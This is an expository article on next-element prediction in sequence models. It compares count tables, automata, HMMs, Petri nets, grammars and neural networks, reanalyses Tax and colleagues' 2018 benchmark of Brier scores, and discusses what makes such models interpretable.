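# Accuracy and interpretability in sequence models: automata, Petri nets and grammars compared with neural networks

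## Sequence models and how their predictions are scored

A sequence model reads a string of symbols from left to right and gives, at any point, a probability for each symbol that could come next. The symbols may be the steps of a loan application, the method calls of a running program or the words of a sentence. The part read so far is called the prefix, and predicting what follows it is called next-element prediction. Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026), in *Promoting Simple Agents*, write a model as a function p(σ | w), where w is the prefix and σ is any symbol of the alphabet or a special stop symbol that marks the end. Without the stop symbol, the probabilities would sum to one separately for each sequence length, and the model would not define a single distribution over finished sequences.

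The models compared in this reference come from three research communities with different aims, which Tax, Teinemaa and van Zelst (2018) describe in *An Interdisciplinary Comparison of Sequence Modeling Methods for Next-Element Prediction*. Machine-learning researchers mostly wanted to automate tasks, such as translation, and cared about accuracy. Researchers in grammar inference assume that an unknown formal language produced the data, and try to recover its rules as an automaton or a grammar. Process mining grew out of business management. Its practitioners start from an event log, which records one sequence for each run of a process, and want a diagram that people in the business can read, with parallel steps drawn as parallel. The three fields worked largely separately until Tax and colleagues tested their models on the same task, where the models meant for human readers were less accurate.

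A small log from the same paper can illustrate how each kind of model works. It contains the sequence a,b,c twice and b,a,c three times. A person looking at it would guess that a and b happen in either order and that c comes last. Suppose a new run has begun with a,b and we want the probability that c comes next.

### Count tables and automata

An n-gram model answers from a table of counts. It looks at the last n−1 symbols, the history, and divides the number of times a symbol followed that history by the number of times the history occurred:

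P(next | history) = count(history, next) / count(history)

With n = 2, the history is one symbol long and the model is a first-order Markov chain. In the log, c follows b twice and a follows b three times. After b, the chain therefore predicts c with probability 2/5 and a with probability 3/5, although no sequence in the log contains a twice. The short history also makes the chain's probabilities for whole sequences inaccurate. It gives a,b,c a probability of only 0.064, and gives 0.24 to a,c, which never occurred.

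With n = 3 the history is a,b. The log contains it twice, both times before c, so c gets probability 1. But longer histories are less likely to turn up again in new data. Pitkow and Pirolli (1999), in *Mining Longest Repeating Subsequences to Predict World Wide Web Surfing*, measured this on visits to xerox.com, training on one day and testing on the next. One-page histories had a match in the training data 87% of the time, and when they did, the prediction was right 23% of the time. For four-page histories the figures were 21% and 41%. The all-k-order Markov model (AKOM) avoids having to choose one length by keeping a table for every history length from 1 to k and using the longest history that matches. With k = 2 it finds a,b and gives c probability 1. For a prefix ending in c,b, a pair the log does not contain, it would use b alone and return 2/5.

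A deterministic probabilistic automaton replaces the table with a finite set of states joined by labelled arrows, each carrying a probability. From any state a symbol leads to at most one next state, so, as *FlexFringe* (2022) puts it, the automaton is in exactly one state at every step. The probability of a sequence is the product along its path. *Learning state machines via efficient hashing of future traces* (2022) gives the formula as

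P(a₁…aₙ) = S(q₀,a₁) × S(q₁,a₂) × … × S(qₙ₋₁,aₙ) × F(qₙ)

where S is the probability of a symbol in a state and F the probability of stopping there. Five states are enough for the example: the start, after a, after b, after both, and the end. The sequence a,b,c then gets 2/5 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 2/5, which is its frequency in the log.

A common method for finding those states in grammar inference starts with a tree of all the prefixes in the data and merges pairs of nodes that have similar continuations. *Interpreting Finite Automata for Sequential Data* (Hammerschmidt, Lin and colleagues, 2016) explains it in plain terms. The tree for the example has seven nodes. After a,b and after b,a the only possible continuation is c, so those two nodes merge, as do the two endings, and five states remain. Process miners have a quicker method, which is to define the state in advance as the set (or the multiset,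 or the exact sequence) of the last k symbols. With sets and k = 2, the prefixes a,b and b,a both lead to the state {a,b}, and all five runs continue from there with c.

Every n-gram model is also an automaton of this kind, with one state for each history, and Bollig and colleagues store theirs that way. Some of these automata can't be written as n-gram models, and Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, call deterministic probabilistic automata "substantially more expressive than n-grams". For instance, an automaton can have separate branches for sequences that start with a and sequences that start with b, so its predictions can still depend on the first symbol a thousand steps later. A table with a fixed window loses the first symbol once it leaves the window.

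### Hidden states and arbitrary weights

In a hidden Markov model (HMM), the symbols no longer determine which state the system is in. The model has transition probabilities between hidden states and emission probabilities for the symbols each state produces. An HMM for the example could have three hidden states in a row. The first emits a with probability 2/5 and b with 3/5, the second emits a with 3/5 and b with 2/5, and the third emits c. After a,b it gives c probability 1. It also gives a,a,c probability 0.24, because the second state's emission does not depend on the first's. To predict from a prefix, one can compute the most likely path through the hidden states (the Viterbi algorithm) or average the predictions of all states, weighted by how likely each state is (the forward algorithm).

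HMMs have the same power as probabilistic automata in which one symbol may lead to several next states. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) notes that one can convert either into the other in polynomial time. *Lower Bounds on the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Language Models* (2024) points out that some nondeterministic probabilistic automata have no deterministic equivalent, whereas ordinary nondeterministic automata always have one. For example, suppose the symbol a leads with equal chance to one of two hidden states, where the first keeps emitting b with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.5. The probability of b is 0.70 after a, 0.76 after a,b and 0.81 after a,b,b, because each b is evidence for the first state. With each further b, the probability rises towards 0.9 and never repeats. A deterministic automaton with finitely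 many states cannot reproduce this because it can make only finitely many different predictions.

A weighted automaton drops the requirement that the numbers on the arrows be probabilities. They can be any real numbers, including negative ones. In the vector-and-matrix notation of *Singular value automata and approximate minimization* (2017), it consists of a starting vector α, a final vector β and one matrix A for each symbol, and the value of a sequence is

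f(x₁…xₙ) = αᵀ A(x₁) … A(xₙ) β

Weighted automata are attractive because linear algebra can find them. The usual method, spectral learning, fills a table (the Hankel matrix) with one row for each prefix and one column for each suffix. Each cell holds the weight of the sequence formed by joining its prefix and suffix. In the example, the row for a,b has one non-zero entry, 2/5 under the suffix c, and the row for b,a has 3/5 in the same column. These rows are multiples of each other, so together they add only one to the rank. The whole table has rank 5, which equals the number of states that the smallest weighted automaton needs. With real data the table is noisy, and a singular value decomposition keeps only the directions with the largest singular values. The result is not guaranteed to be a probability distribution, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav criticize as a defect of weighted automata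 learned in this way.

### Petri nets and grammars

A Petri net shows parallel steps directly. It has places, drawn as circles, and transitions, drawn as boxes, with arrows between them. Tokens sit in the places, and their arrangement, called the marking, is the state of the net. A transition can fire when each of its input places holds a token. Firing removes one token from each input place and adds one to each output place.

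In the example, the net starts with one token in each of two places. Transition a moves the first token to a third place, and b moves the second to a fourth. Transition c needs a token in both the third and the fourth. Either a or b can fire first, but after both have fired only c can, so the net gives c probability 1. The net allows exactly the two sequences in the log, so it has perfect fitness (the model covers the observed behaviour) and perfect precision (it allows little else), two criteria used in process mining. A net's size advantage over an automaton grows quickly with the number of parallel steps. For ten parallel steps, a net needs ten transitions and twenty places, while an automaton needs 1,024 states, one for each combination of finished steps.

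An ordinary Petri net has no probabilities, and process discovery, the learning of such diagrams from logs, usually supplies none. At the start of the example, both a and b can fire, but the diagram does not show how often each does. Tax and colleagues tried giving every transition that can fire an equal chance, as the diagram suggests to a reader, and using frequencies counted from the log, here 2/5 and 3/5. When a prefix does not fit the net, as with a,c, they look for the firing sequence with the fewest deviations from what was recorded. Two explanations of a,c need only one deviation each. Either b happened but was not recorded, and the run is over, or the c is a stray entry, and b comes next. The method does not use probabilities to break such ties.

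Probabilistic context-free grammars, which come from the study of language, consist of rules for rewriting symbols, each with a probability. Three rules are enough here: S becomes X c with probability 1, X becomes a b with probability 2/5, and X becomes b a with probability 3/5. The probability of a derivation is the product of its rules' probabilities, and the probability of a string is the sum over its derivations. The probability that a symbol comes next is the total probability of all complete strings that begin with the prefix followed by that symbol, divided by the total for all complete strings that begin with the prefix. After a,b this again gives c probability 1. These grammars differ from automata in that a rule may contain the symbol it rewrites. For example, a rule that turns S into an opening bracket, another S and a closing bracket produces nesting to any depth, which no finite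 set of states can track.

### Neural networks

The state of a neural network is a list of numbers with no label on any of them. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) updates its list after every symbol:

Cₜ = fₜ × Cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × C̃ₜ

Here Cₜ₋₁ is the old memory and C̃ₜ is the new material. The gates fₜ and iₜ, numbers between 0 and 1, control how much of each goes into the new memory. The network computes the gates from the current symbol and its own previous output, and a final layer turns its new output into probabilities. A transformer uses attention instead of a running memory. At each position, it computes a weight for every earlier position and combines their contents using those weights, so a symbol at the start of the prefix can directly affect the prediction at the end.

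Training gradually adjusts the weights of either network to raise the probability it gives to the sequences in the data. In the example, both networks can come close to giving c probability 1, but the exact figure depends on the network's size, its random starting weights and the length of training. In the benchmark in *David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction* (Weytjens and Weber, 2026), the smallest LSTM has about 40,000 adjustable numbers and the largest transformer has about 4 billion.

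### Scoring a prediction

Suppose the run that began a,b continues with c. The Markov chain had predicted a with probability 3/5, b with probability 0 and c with probability 2/5. A score measures how bad that prediction was.

Accuracy is the share of prefixes for which the model's most probable symbol is the one that came next. The chain's most probable symbol was a, so by this measure its prediction was wrong. Accuracy is easy to understand, but it ignores the probability the model gave its prediction, and when a few symbols dominate the data, a model can score well without ever predicting a rare one correctly. Weytjens and Weber therefore also report macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives rare and common symbols equal weight.

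A ranking measure gives some credit for a near miss. Balle, Eyraud and colleagues (2016), in *Results of the Sequence PredIction ChallengE (SPiCe)*, asked for the five most probable symbols in order and scored them by normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG at 5. Where the true distribution p is known, as with synthetic data, the score for a list â₁…â₅ is

NDCG₅ = [ Σₖ p(âₖ) / log₂(k+1) ] / [ Σₖ pₖ / log₂(k+1) ]

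with k running from 1 to 5 and p₁ to p₅ standing for the five largest true probabilities. A perfect order scores 1. On real data one knows only which symbol actually came, and the formula shrinks to 1/log₂(rank + 1), or zero if the symbol is not on the list. First place earns 1, second 0.63 and fifth 0.39. The chain has c in second place.

The Brier score is the sum, over all symbols, of the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for the symbol that occurred, 0 for the rest). For the chain this is 0.6² + 0² + (0.4 − 1)² = 0.72. Tax and colleagues average over the symbols instead of summing, which gives 0.24. Log loss depends only on the probability of the symbol that occurred, and here it is −log₂ 0.4 = 1.32 bits. Lower is better for both measures, and a model gets the best expected score on either by giving the true probabilities.

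| Prediction after a,b | Brier, summed | Brier, averaged | Log loss (bits) | Top choice | NDCG at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order Markov chain | 0.72 | 0.24 | 1.32 | wrong | 0.63 |
| Equal chances for a, b and c | 0.67 | 0.22 | 1.58 | tie | depends on the tie |
| Petri net | 0 | 0 | 0 | right | 1 |

On this prediction, the chain does worse than uniform guessing by the Brier score but better by log loss. The Brier score penalises the chain for putting 3/5 on a single wrong symbol. Log loss depends only on the probability given to the correct symbol, c, and the chain gives it 2/5 rather than 1/3. So the choice of score can determine which of two models looks better.

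The Brier score and log loss also differ when an event occurs that the model had ruled out. If the run had continued a,b,b, the chain's summed Brier score would have been 1.52, which is poor but finite, and its log loss would have been infinite. N-gram models therefore need smoothing, which moves a little probability to unseen events. The simplest kind adds one to every count. With the stop symbol as a fourth possibility, the chain's probability for c after b drops from 2/5 to 3/9, and that for b rises from 0 to 1/9. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, consider add-one smoothing too crude for modern use and treat it as a baseline.

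Language researchers usually report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average log loss in bits. The chain's single prediction has perplexity 2.5, equivalent to a choice among 2.5 equally likely symbols. In an illustration by Jurafsky and Martin with newspaper text, perplexity is 962 for a table of single-word frequencies, 170 for a model that uses one previous word, and 109 for a model that uses two. Perplexity also depends on conventions such as whether the stop symbol is counted. The chain's perplexity on the sequence a,b,c is 2.5, but it falls to 1.99 if the stop symbol, which the chain predicts with certainty, counts as a fourth prediction.

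Averaged Brier scores can mislead in a similar way. The summed score lies between 0 and 2 for any alphabet size, so dividing it by the number of symbols K makes it smaller as K grows, even when the predictions are no better. Blind guessing, for example, has an averaged score of (K − 1)/K², which is 0.059 for 16 symbols and 0.021 for 47. The scores that Tax and colleagues report for random guessing fall similarly: 0.0620 on a hospital log with 16 symbols, 0.0417 with 23, 0.0381 with 27, and 0.0213 on a NASA software log with 47. Their best model on the hospital log scored 0.0262, which is worse than random guessing on the NASA log. Averaged Brier scores can rank models on one dataset, but comparing them across datasets is meaningless unless one first compares each score with guessing on the same data. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexities, too, are comparable only between models with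 identical vocabularies.

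## The 2018 comparison of three research fields

Tax and colleagues ran eighteen models on four datasets. The same three researchers had already published a smaller comparison in 2018, limited to business logs, in which LSTMs described unseen runs more accurately than discovered process models did. The larger comparison added grammar inference and a software log. It went online in 2018, and the journal version appeared in *Software and Systems Modeling* in 2020.

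### The data and the procedure

Three of the four datasets are event logs from organisations. One records the receipt phase of building permit applications at a Dutch municipality, another records loan applications at a large financial institution, and the third records the care of patients with sepsis. The symbols in the fourth dataset, from NASA, are method calls logged during unit tests of software for the agency's Crew Exploration Vehicle.

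| Dataset | Sequences | Events | Different symbols | Events per sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building permits | 1,434 | 8,577 | 27 | 6.0 |
| Loan applications | 13,087 | 164,506 | 23 | 12.6 |
| Sepsis patients | 1,050 | 15,214 | 16 | 14.5 |
| NASA software | 2,566 | 36,819 | 47 | 14.3 |

The models received only sequences of symbols. Many prediction methods for business processes also use other data attached to each step, but this experiment cannot show how much that data would help any of the models.

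In each trial, the researchers trained the model on a random two thirds of the sequences and tested it on the remaining third. They compared the model's probabilities with the symbol that came next after every prefix of every test sequence, and took the mean Brier score. They ran three trials with different random splits and reported the average and a 95% confidence interval.

Most of the models have settings that the researchers had to choose, such as the longest history k in AKOM. They trained each model on 80% of the training sequences, kept whichever setting had the best Brier score on the other 20%, and then retrained the model on the full training set. For AKOM they tried every k from 1 to 19. For the HMM they tried a small grid of hidden-state counts and types of regularisation, which are methods that keep a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data.

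The three neural networks were a plain recurrent network, an LSTM and a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. They have too many possible settings for an exhaustive search, so a search algorithm proposed promising combinations of one to three layers, 10 to 150 units per layer, and various learning rates and strengths of regularisation. These networks are not large by today's standards, and the comparison includes no transformer. Weytjens and Weber tested much bigger models on similar logs in 2026.

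### How a Petri net predicts the next symbol

To predict with a Petri net, one finds the marking that corresponds to the prefix, then divides the probability among the transitions that can fire there. Tax and colleagues explain their method using a small net with eight visible steps, a to h. After a and b, the only possible step is d, followed by an optional e and then f, g or h.

To find the marking, the method uses an alignment, which matches recorded symbols to transitions with the same labels along a path through the net. Firing the transitions named in the prefix one after another would be simpler, but it fails if the prefix contains something the net does not allow, and it can go wrong when two transitions have the same label. In an alignment, a transition without a recorded symbol counts as a step that happened but is missing from the record, and a recorded symbol without a transition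 counts as a stray entry. The best alignment has the fewest missing steps and stray entries in total. For example, if the sequence is a,b,e,e,g and the net requires a d before g and allows only one e there, the best alignment has two deviations, a missing d and a stray e.

An ordinary alignment must run to the end of the process, which makes it unsuitable for a prefix. For a,b it would add d, skip the optional e and finish with g, although none of this has happened yet. A prefix-alignment may stop at any marking from which the end is still reachable. For a,b it stops right after b, at a marking where only d can fire, so the prediction is d with probability 1.

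The prefix a,b,d is more interesting because two transitions can now fire. One is e. The other is a silent transition, which changes the marking without producing a symbol, and here it serves to skip e. With equal chances, each gets 1/2. After the silent transition, any of f, g and h can fire, each with probability 1/3. The predictions are therefore

P(e) = 1/2

P(f) = P(g) = P(h) = 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6

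Here one can calculate the probabilities by hand, but other nets have long chains or even endless loops of silent transitions. The researchers therefore estimated the probabilities by simulation. Starting from the marking, the program fires transitions at random until it fires one with a visible label, then records the label and returns to the marking to start again. A symbol's predicted probability is the share of simulations that end in that symbol.

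As an alternative to equal chances, the researchers learned the probabilities from the training data. They aligned every training prefix and counted how often each transition had to fire next at each marking to explain the following symbol. If 100 training prefixes led to the marking after a,b,d and 80 of them continued with e, then e would get a probability of 0.8 and the silent transition 0.2. The symbols f, g and h would share that 0.2 according to the counts at the marking that the silent transition leads to.

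The counts belong to transitions, so the predictor can give probability only to symbols the net permits at that point. The researchers mention that they could have stored the frequencies of the next symbols with each marking instead, but they decided against it because such a predictor could forecast steps that the diagram rules out. As a result of their choice, a symbol that the discovery algorithm wrongly excludes gets probability zero, however often it occurred in training.

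### The discovery algorithms

The nets came from seven process discovery algorithms. One of them, the Inductive Miner, first builds a graph showing which symbols directly follow which, and how often. This graph is close to a first-order Markov chain. The algorithm then looks for ways to divide the symbols into groups so that all the arrows between groups run in the same direction. It uses these divisions to build a tree of nested blocks, which can always be converted into a net whose runs can finish properly. A variant deletes the rare arrows first, and the researchers ran it with thresholds of 20% and 50%.

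The Heuristics Miner and the Split Miner apply rules of thumb to the frequencies to decide which steps follow one another, exclude one another or run in parallel. Neither guarantees a net in which every run can finish properly. The ILP (integer linear programming) Miner treats discovery as an optimisation problem and adds only places that still permit everything in the training log. The Evolutionary Tree Miner improves a population of candidate models by criteria such as fitness and precision. The Indulpet Miner starts with the Inductive Miner, then uses other algorithms, including the evolutionary one, for the parts of the log that the Inductive Miner describes only vaguely.

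None of these algorithms is designed to minimise the Brier score, and process mining and machine learning also define generalisation differently. In process mining, a model generalises well if it allows behaviour that has not occurred yet but could, so a model that allows every possible sequence generalises perfectly. In machine learning, a model has to give unseen sequences a high probability, which means giving other sequences a low one, because probabilities sum to one. Process miners have also usually measured generalisation on the same log they used to discover the model. The 2018 comparison applied the machine-learning standard to their algorithms, using separate test data.

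### The window-based automaton

Process mining also contributed a much simpler model, an automaton whose states are the last k symbols, stored as a sequence, a multiset or a set. A multiset records how many times each symbol occurs but not their order, and a set records only which symbols occur. For the sequence a,b,b,c and k = 2, the states after each symbol are as follows.

| Symbols read | Sequence | Multiset | Set |
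|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | one a | {a} |
| a,b | a,b | one a, one b | {a,b} |
| a,b,b | b,b | two b | {b} |
| a,b,b,c | b,c | one b, one c | {b,c} |

Training the automaton means counting how often each symbol follows each state and dividing by the total for that state. To predict, the automaton looks up the state for the last k symbols. If k = 2 and the whole training log is a,b,b,c, any prefix that ends in b,b leads to the state {b} in the set version, and the automaton predicts c with probability 1.

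A prefix ending in b,d would lead to the state {b,d}, which does not exist. The automaton then falls back on the overall frequencies in the log: 1/4 for a, 1/2 for b and 1/4 for c. AKOM handles this better because it tries a shorter history before giving up on the context. But the set and multiset versions pool the counts for histories that differ only in order, so each state is based on more data. The sequence version does no pooling and is a Markov chain of order k with a crude fallback. The researchers used validation data to choose among the three versions and values of k from 1 to 19.

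### Results

The table gives mean Brier scores, where lower is better. For Petri nets, it shows the best score among the eight nets on each dataset (one net from each of seven algorithms, plus a second from the Inductive Miner at a different threshold).

| Model | Building permits | Loan applications | Sepsis patients | NASA software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AKOM | 0.0070 | 0.0119 | 0.0262 | 0.0049 |
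| Window-based automaton | 0.0072 | 0.0120 | 0.0283 | 0.0052 |
| LSTM | 0.0075 | 0.0122 | 0.0277 | 0.0049 |
| GRU | 0.0073 | 0.0127 | 0.0277 | 0.0048 |
| Plain recurrent network | 0.0072 | 0.0159 | 0.0277 | 0.0048 |
| Second-order Markov chain | 0.0110 | 0.0135 | 0.0313 | 0.0052 |
| First-order Markov chain | 0.0114 | 0.0207 | 0.0342 | 0.0066 |
| Hidden Markov model | 0.0184 | 0.0188 | 0.0340 | 0.0081 |
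| Best Petri net, learned probabilities | 0.0099 | 0.0226 | 0.0372 | 0.0106 |
| Best Petri net, equal chances | 0.0167 | 0.0252 | 0.0442 | 0.0152 |
| Guessing by overall frequency | 0.0336 | 0.0402 | 0.0542 | 0.0209 |

The spectral learner, the only method from grammar inference, did about as well as the Petri nets with learned probabilities.

In the 2018 abstract, Tax and colleagues conclude that machine-learning techniques, which generally do not aim at interpretability, outperform those from process mining and grammar inference. By 2020 the wording had become "tend to outperform". The best model on three of the four datasets is AKOM, a set of count tables that Pitkow and Pirolli had applied to web surfing in 1999. On the fourth, the NASA log, a GRU scores highest, by 0.0001. These results do not support later citations of the comparison as evidence that deep learning gives the best results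 overall.

The top scores are very close. On the loan applications, AKOM leads the LSTM by 0.0003. Multiplying this by the 23 symbols gives a difference of 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 2. On the building permits, the confidence intervals of all three networks include AKOM's score. AKOM has a clearer lead on the sepsis log, where its interval does not overlap the networks' intervals.

The scores also do not separate the fields very well. The window-based automaton comes from process mining, and its error is 1% above that of the best model on the loan applications, 3% on the building permits and 8% on each of the other two datasets. It beats the LSTM on two datasets. The HMM comes from machine learning and had its settings tuned, but it did worse on the building permits than seven of the eight Petri nets with learned probabilities. The abstract's conclusion holds only if the discovered nets represent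 process mining, the spectral learner represents grammar inference, and AKOM counts as a model that was not meant to be interpretable. The researchers call the automaton's accuracy remarkable because its states have a readable meaning, and they concede that AKOM is interpretable in the weaker of the two senses they distinguish.

The discovered nets do lag, and by a good deal. One way to compare the size of the lag across datasets is to ask how much of the error of frequency guessing each model removes. Computed from the table, the shares are these:

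| Share of guessing error removed | Building permits | Loan applications | Sepsis patients | NASA software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AKOM | 79% | 70% | 52% | 77% |
| First-order Markov chain | 66% | 49% | 37% | 68% |
| Best Petri net, learned probabilities | 71% | 44% | 31% | 49% |

On the building permits, where the sequences are short, the best net comes close to AKOM's accuracy and beats both simple Markov chains. On the other three datasets, it loses to Active LeZi, a predictor that other researchers had adapted from a file-compression algorithm, and even to the first-order chain. The Inductive Miner begins with almost the same information as a first-order chain, yet the chain has a lower error than every version of the Inductive Miner's nets on all four datasets. Information useful for prediction must therefore get lost when the algorithm turns the graph into a net.

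Some nets predicted worse than a baseline that gives every symbol the same chance. On the sepsis log, the net from the Inductive Miner with the 50% threshold had an error of 0.0664 even with learned probabilities, against 0.0620 for the baseline. On the NASA log, the ILP Miner's net had an error of 0.0232, against 0.0213 for the baseline. The ILP Miner's net is guaranteed to allow everything in the training log, but this evidently does not make it a good predictor.

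### Learned against equal branching probabilities

Learning the branching probabilities is the only improvement in the comparison that leaves the diagram unchanged. It lowered the error in 27 of the 32 combinations of net and dataset, made no difference in three and raised it slightly in two. Both increases were on the loan applications, for the ILP and Indulpet nets, and were smaller than the confidence intervals.

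The largest gain from learned probabilities came on the building permits. With equal chances, the Split Miner's net had an error of 0.0262 and ranked seventh of the eight nets. With learned probabilities, its error fell to 0.0099 and it ranked first. Its structure was evidently good, and most of the error had come from giving common and rare branches the same probability. On the NASA log, the same algorithm's error fell only from 0.0160 to 0.0155, so the probabilities were not the main problem there.

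The equal-chance scores measure the diagram as process miners usually show it to people in the business. On the building permits, even the best such diagram had more than twice AKOM's error. Printing the learned probabilities next to the branches would give readers a better forecast from the same diagram. But even with those probabilities, the diagrams were still less accurate than AKOM on every dataset, so equal branching chances explain only part of the difference.

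### How much the design can bear

The researchers did not tune all the models equally. They searched for good settings for the networks, AKOM, the HMM and the window-based automaton, but mostly ran the discovery algorithms with their defaults, because computing the prefix-alignments took too long to repeat for many candidates. The one setting they did vary, the filtering threshold, shows that tuning could affect the results. On the NASA log with learned probabilities, the Inductive Miner's error was 0.0202 without filtering, 0.0106 with the 20% threshold and 0.0207 with the 50% threshold. An intermediate threshold might have reduced the error further.

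However, the table above favours the Petri nets because it reports the best of eight for each dataset, selected using the test scores. The settings for AKOM and the neural networks were chosen using the validation data. Even with this advantage, the Petri nets' errors are between 1.4 and 2.2 times those of the best model. Tuning would probably have narrowed the gap, but the experiment does not show by how much.

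The researchers see the main limitation as the use of alignments that do not account for probability. Their example net shows how much a tie between two alignments can matter. For the prefix a,b,e, they assume that d happened but was not recorded, which counts as one deviation. This puts the run just after e, where f, g and h each have probability 1/3 if they are equally likely. Treating e as a stray entry also counts as one deviation, but leaves the run just after b, where d has probability 1.

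Prefixes that fit the net perfectly can be ambiguous too, since alignments don't penalize silent transitions. After a,b,d, the net may or may not have skipped e already. If it has, e gets probability 0 instead of 1/2. Methods for finding the most probable alignment existed in 2018, but some relied on heuristics that can miss it, another had to compute every optimal alignment, which is intractable, and nobody had extended any of them to prefixes. How much this reduced the nets' accuracy is unknown. The reduction would be largest for nets with many silent transitions and for logs with many irregular runs.

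An interval estimated from only three random splits is very uncertain. The paper's description also suggests that the researchers drew the splits separately for each combination of model and dataset, so two models may have been tested on different sequences. The scores for uniform guessing may be a sign that this had an effect. They depend only on the number of symbols K, so they should not vary between splits, but on the sepsis log they have an interval of ±0.0061. Most likely, some splits lacked a rare symbol, which changed the number the score was divided by. Dividing by 15 instead of 16 raises a score by 7%, which is more than AKOM's 6% lead over the networks on that log. The narrow intervals of AKOM and the networks suggest that K did not vary much within each model's trials, but a lead this small is not reliable evidence that count tables are better. It is much safer to conclude that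 the leading models perform similarly.

The random split may also have helped the count-based models. If a log contains the same sequence many times, a random split puts copies of it in both the training and test data. Average sequence lengths here range from 6 to 14.5 symbols, so a table that covers histories of up to 19 symbols can store most sequences whole and match them in the test data. A split by date would have tested whether a model still works after the process has changed, which is harder.

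The choice of score helped models that assign zero probability to some symbols, which Petri nets do more than most. Under log loss, Petri nets, like n-gram tables, would have needed smoothing before they could be compared.

The conclusion about grammar inference has the weakest support because it rests on one method, spectral learning. The comparison omits the field's usual technique, merging the states of a prefix tree, which produces the kind of automaton that a person could read. Spectral learning is an odd representative of interpretable models because its weighted automata can have negative numbers on their arrows. It also depends on settings, above all the rank, and Tax and colleagues list no search for them. Liza and Grześ, who did attend to the rank, report in *A Spectral Method that Worked Well in the SPiCe'16 Competition* that spectral learning beat their own count-based method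 on most of the competition's problems.

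## What it means for a sequence model to be interpretable

Whether interpretable models lost the 2018 comparison depends on which models count as interpretable. Tax and colleagues mostly judged this by the aims of the field a model came from. Only at the end of their results did they look at the models themselves, using two thresholds. A model meets the lower threshold, being traceable, if a person can find what made it give a particular prediction. It meets the higher one, being comprehensible as a whole, if a person can learn how it behaves in general by looking at it.

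AKOM is traceable, because a reader can find out why it predicted c by looking up the longest matching history and reading the counts. But Tax and colleagues deny that it is comprehensible as a whole, since a reader would have to take in k separate Markov models. They consider the window-based automaton both traceable and comprehensible, because its states have a readable meaning.

The number of tables is a poor reason for treating AKOM and the window-based automaton differently. For a process with 24 activities and histories of up to four steps, AKOM's largest table can have 24⁴ = 331,776 histories, and its three smaller tables together add at most 14,424, or about 4%. Without the smaller tables, AKOM would be a single Markov chain, which is the sequence version of the window-based automaton and hardly easier to understand than AKOM with all four tables. The versions of the automaton that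 ignore order are smaller, but for full windows the multiset version can still have 17,550 states and the set version 12,950. Real logs contain only a fraction of these combinations, but Tax and colleagues allowed windows of up to 19 symbols and do not report how many states the chosen automata had. Their argument shows that a reader can understand each state, but not that a reader can understand the whole automaton.

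### Transparency

Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that papers called models interpretable without defining the word. He proposed several narrower terms, three of which describe forms of transparency, or ways of understanding how a model works.

A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Lipton noted that this can refer to either the size of the model or the work needed for one prediction, and that the two can grow at very different rates. In a decision tree, his example, the path from root to leaf may be short even if the tree is enormous. Similarly, a deterministic automaton processes a prefix of ten symbols in ten steps whether it has five states or 5,000. A two-state HMM over 24 activities has only 49 free parameters, but each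 symbol of the prefix requires about six multiplications. An LSTM with one layer of 150 units, the largest layer that Tax and colleagues tried, has about 105,000 weights and requires roughly a million multiplications for ten symbols.

Lipton concludes that no type of model is interpretable in itself, because a long enough list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The survey *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) agrees that simple rules are not enough, since nobody can work through a very large number of them in their head. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares several types of model, limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

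Decomposability requires each part of a model (every input, parameter and calculation) to have an intuitive explanation, but it doesn't limit the number of parts. A 5-gram table meets this requirement very well because each entry has a plain meaning, such as "after these four steps, approval followed 12 times out of 40", even though printing the table with one history per line would take some 6,600 pages.

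Lipton warns that readable parts can mislead. In a linear model, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age and other risk factors. Count tables have the same weakness. In the small log of a,b,c and b,a,c, the first-order chain has the entry "after b, c follows with probability 2/5". This figure is correct, but it averages two situations that the table does not distinguish. If b came first, c never follows it directly, and if b came after a, c always does.

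Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, concerns training. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but deep networks have no such guarantee. Count tables are algorithmically transparent because counting has only one result. HMMs are not, because the usual training method, the Baum-Welch algorithm, improves a starting guess step by step and can produce different models from different starting guesses.

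Later papers changed the meaning of algorithmic transparency. In *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, it means that one can follow how the trained model gets from input to output. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), another survey, treats the three terms as nested, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This is wrong in Lipton's sense of the term, because a person can work through a two-state HMM by hand even though its training might have produced a different model.

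### Explanations after the fact

Lipton puts post hoc explanation in a separate category. Such explanations give information about a trained model without necessarily revealing how it works. They can be a written justification, a picture, or a list of similar cases. Their advantage is that they leave the model unchanged, so it loses no accuracy.

Shickel and Rashidi (2020), in *Sequential Interpretability*, review methods for interpreting neural networks that process sequences. One method finds the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. In networks that process text letter by letter, researchers found memory cells that respond to quoted passages. Saliency methods estimate how strongly each step of the input affects the output, and attention weights show which steps the network used most. These methods can suggest which symbols mattered for a prediction, but they reveal much less about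 what the network did with them.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, the main critic of this approach, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that a separate explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it were, one could use it in place of the original model. A surrogate that agrees with a model 90% of the time is wrong about it in the other 10% of cases. Even a surrogate that always agrees may reach its predictions in a different way. For example, if a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, which both correlate with race in the American data, a surrogate based on race could reproduce many of the predictions and create the false impression that the model uses race. This objection applies to any automaton that researchers extract from a trained network to explain it.

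Rudin prefers models that are interpretable by construction. Such a model is "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the domain. She says no single definition of interpretability can serve all purposes, but for structured data she often finds sparsity a useful measure of it, since people can handle only about seven things at once.

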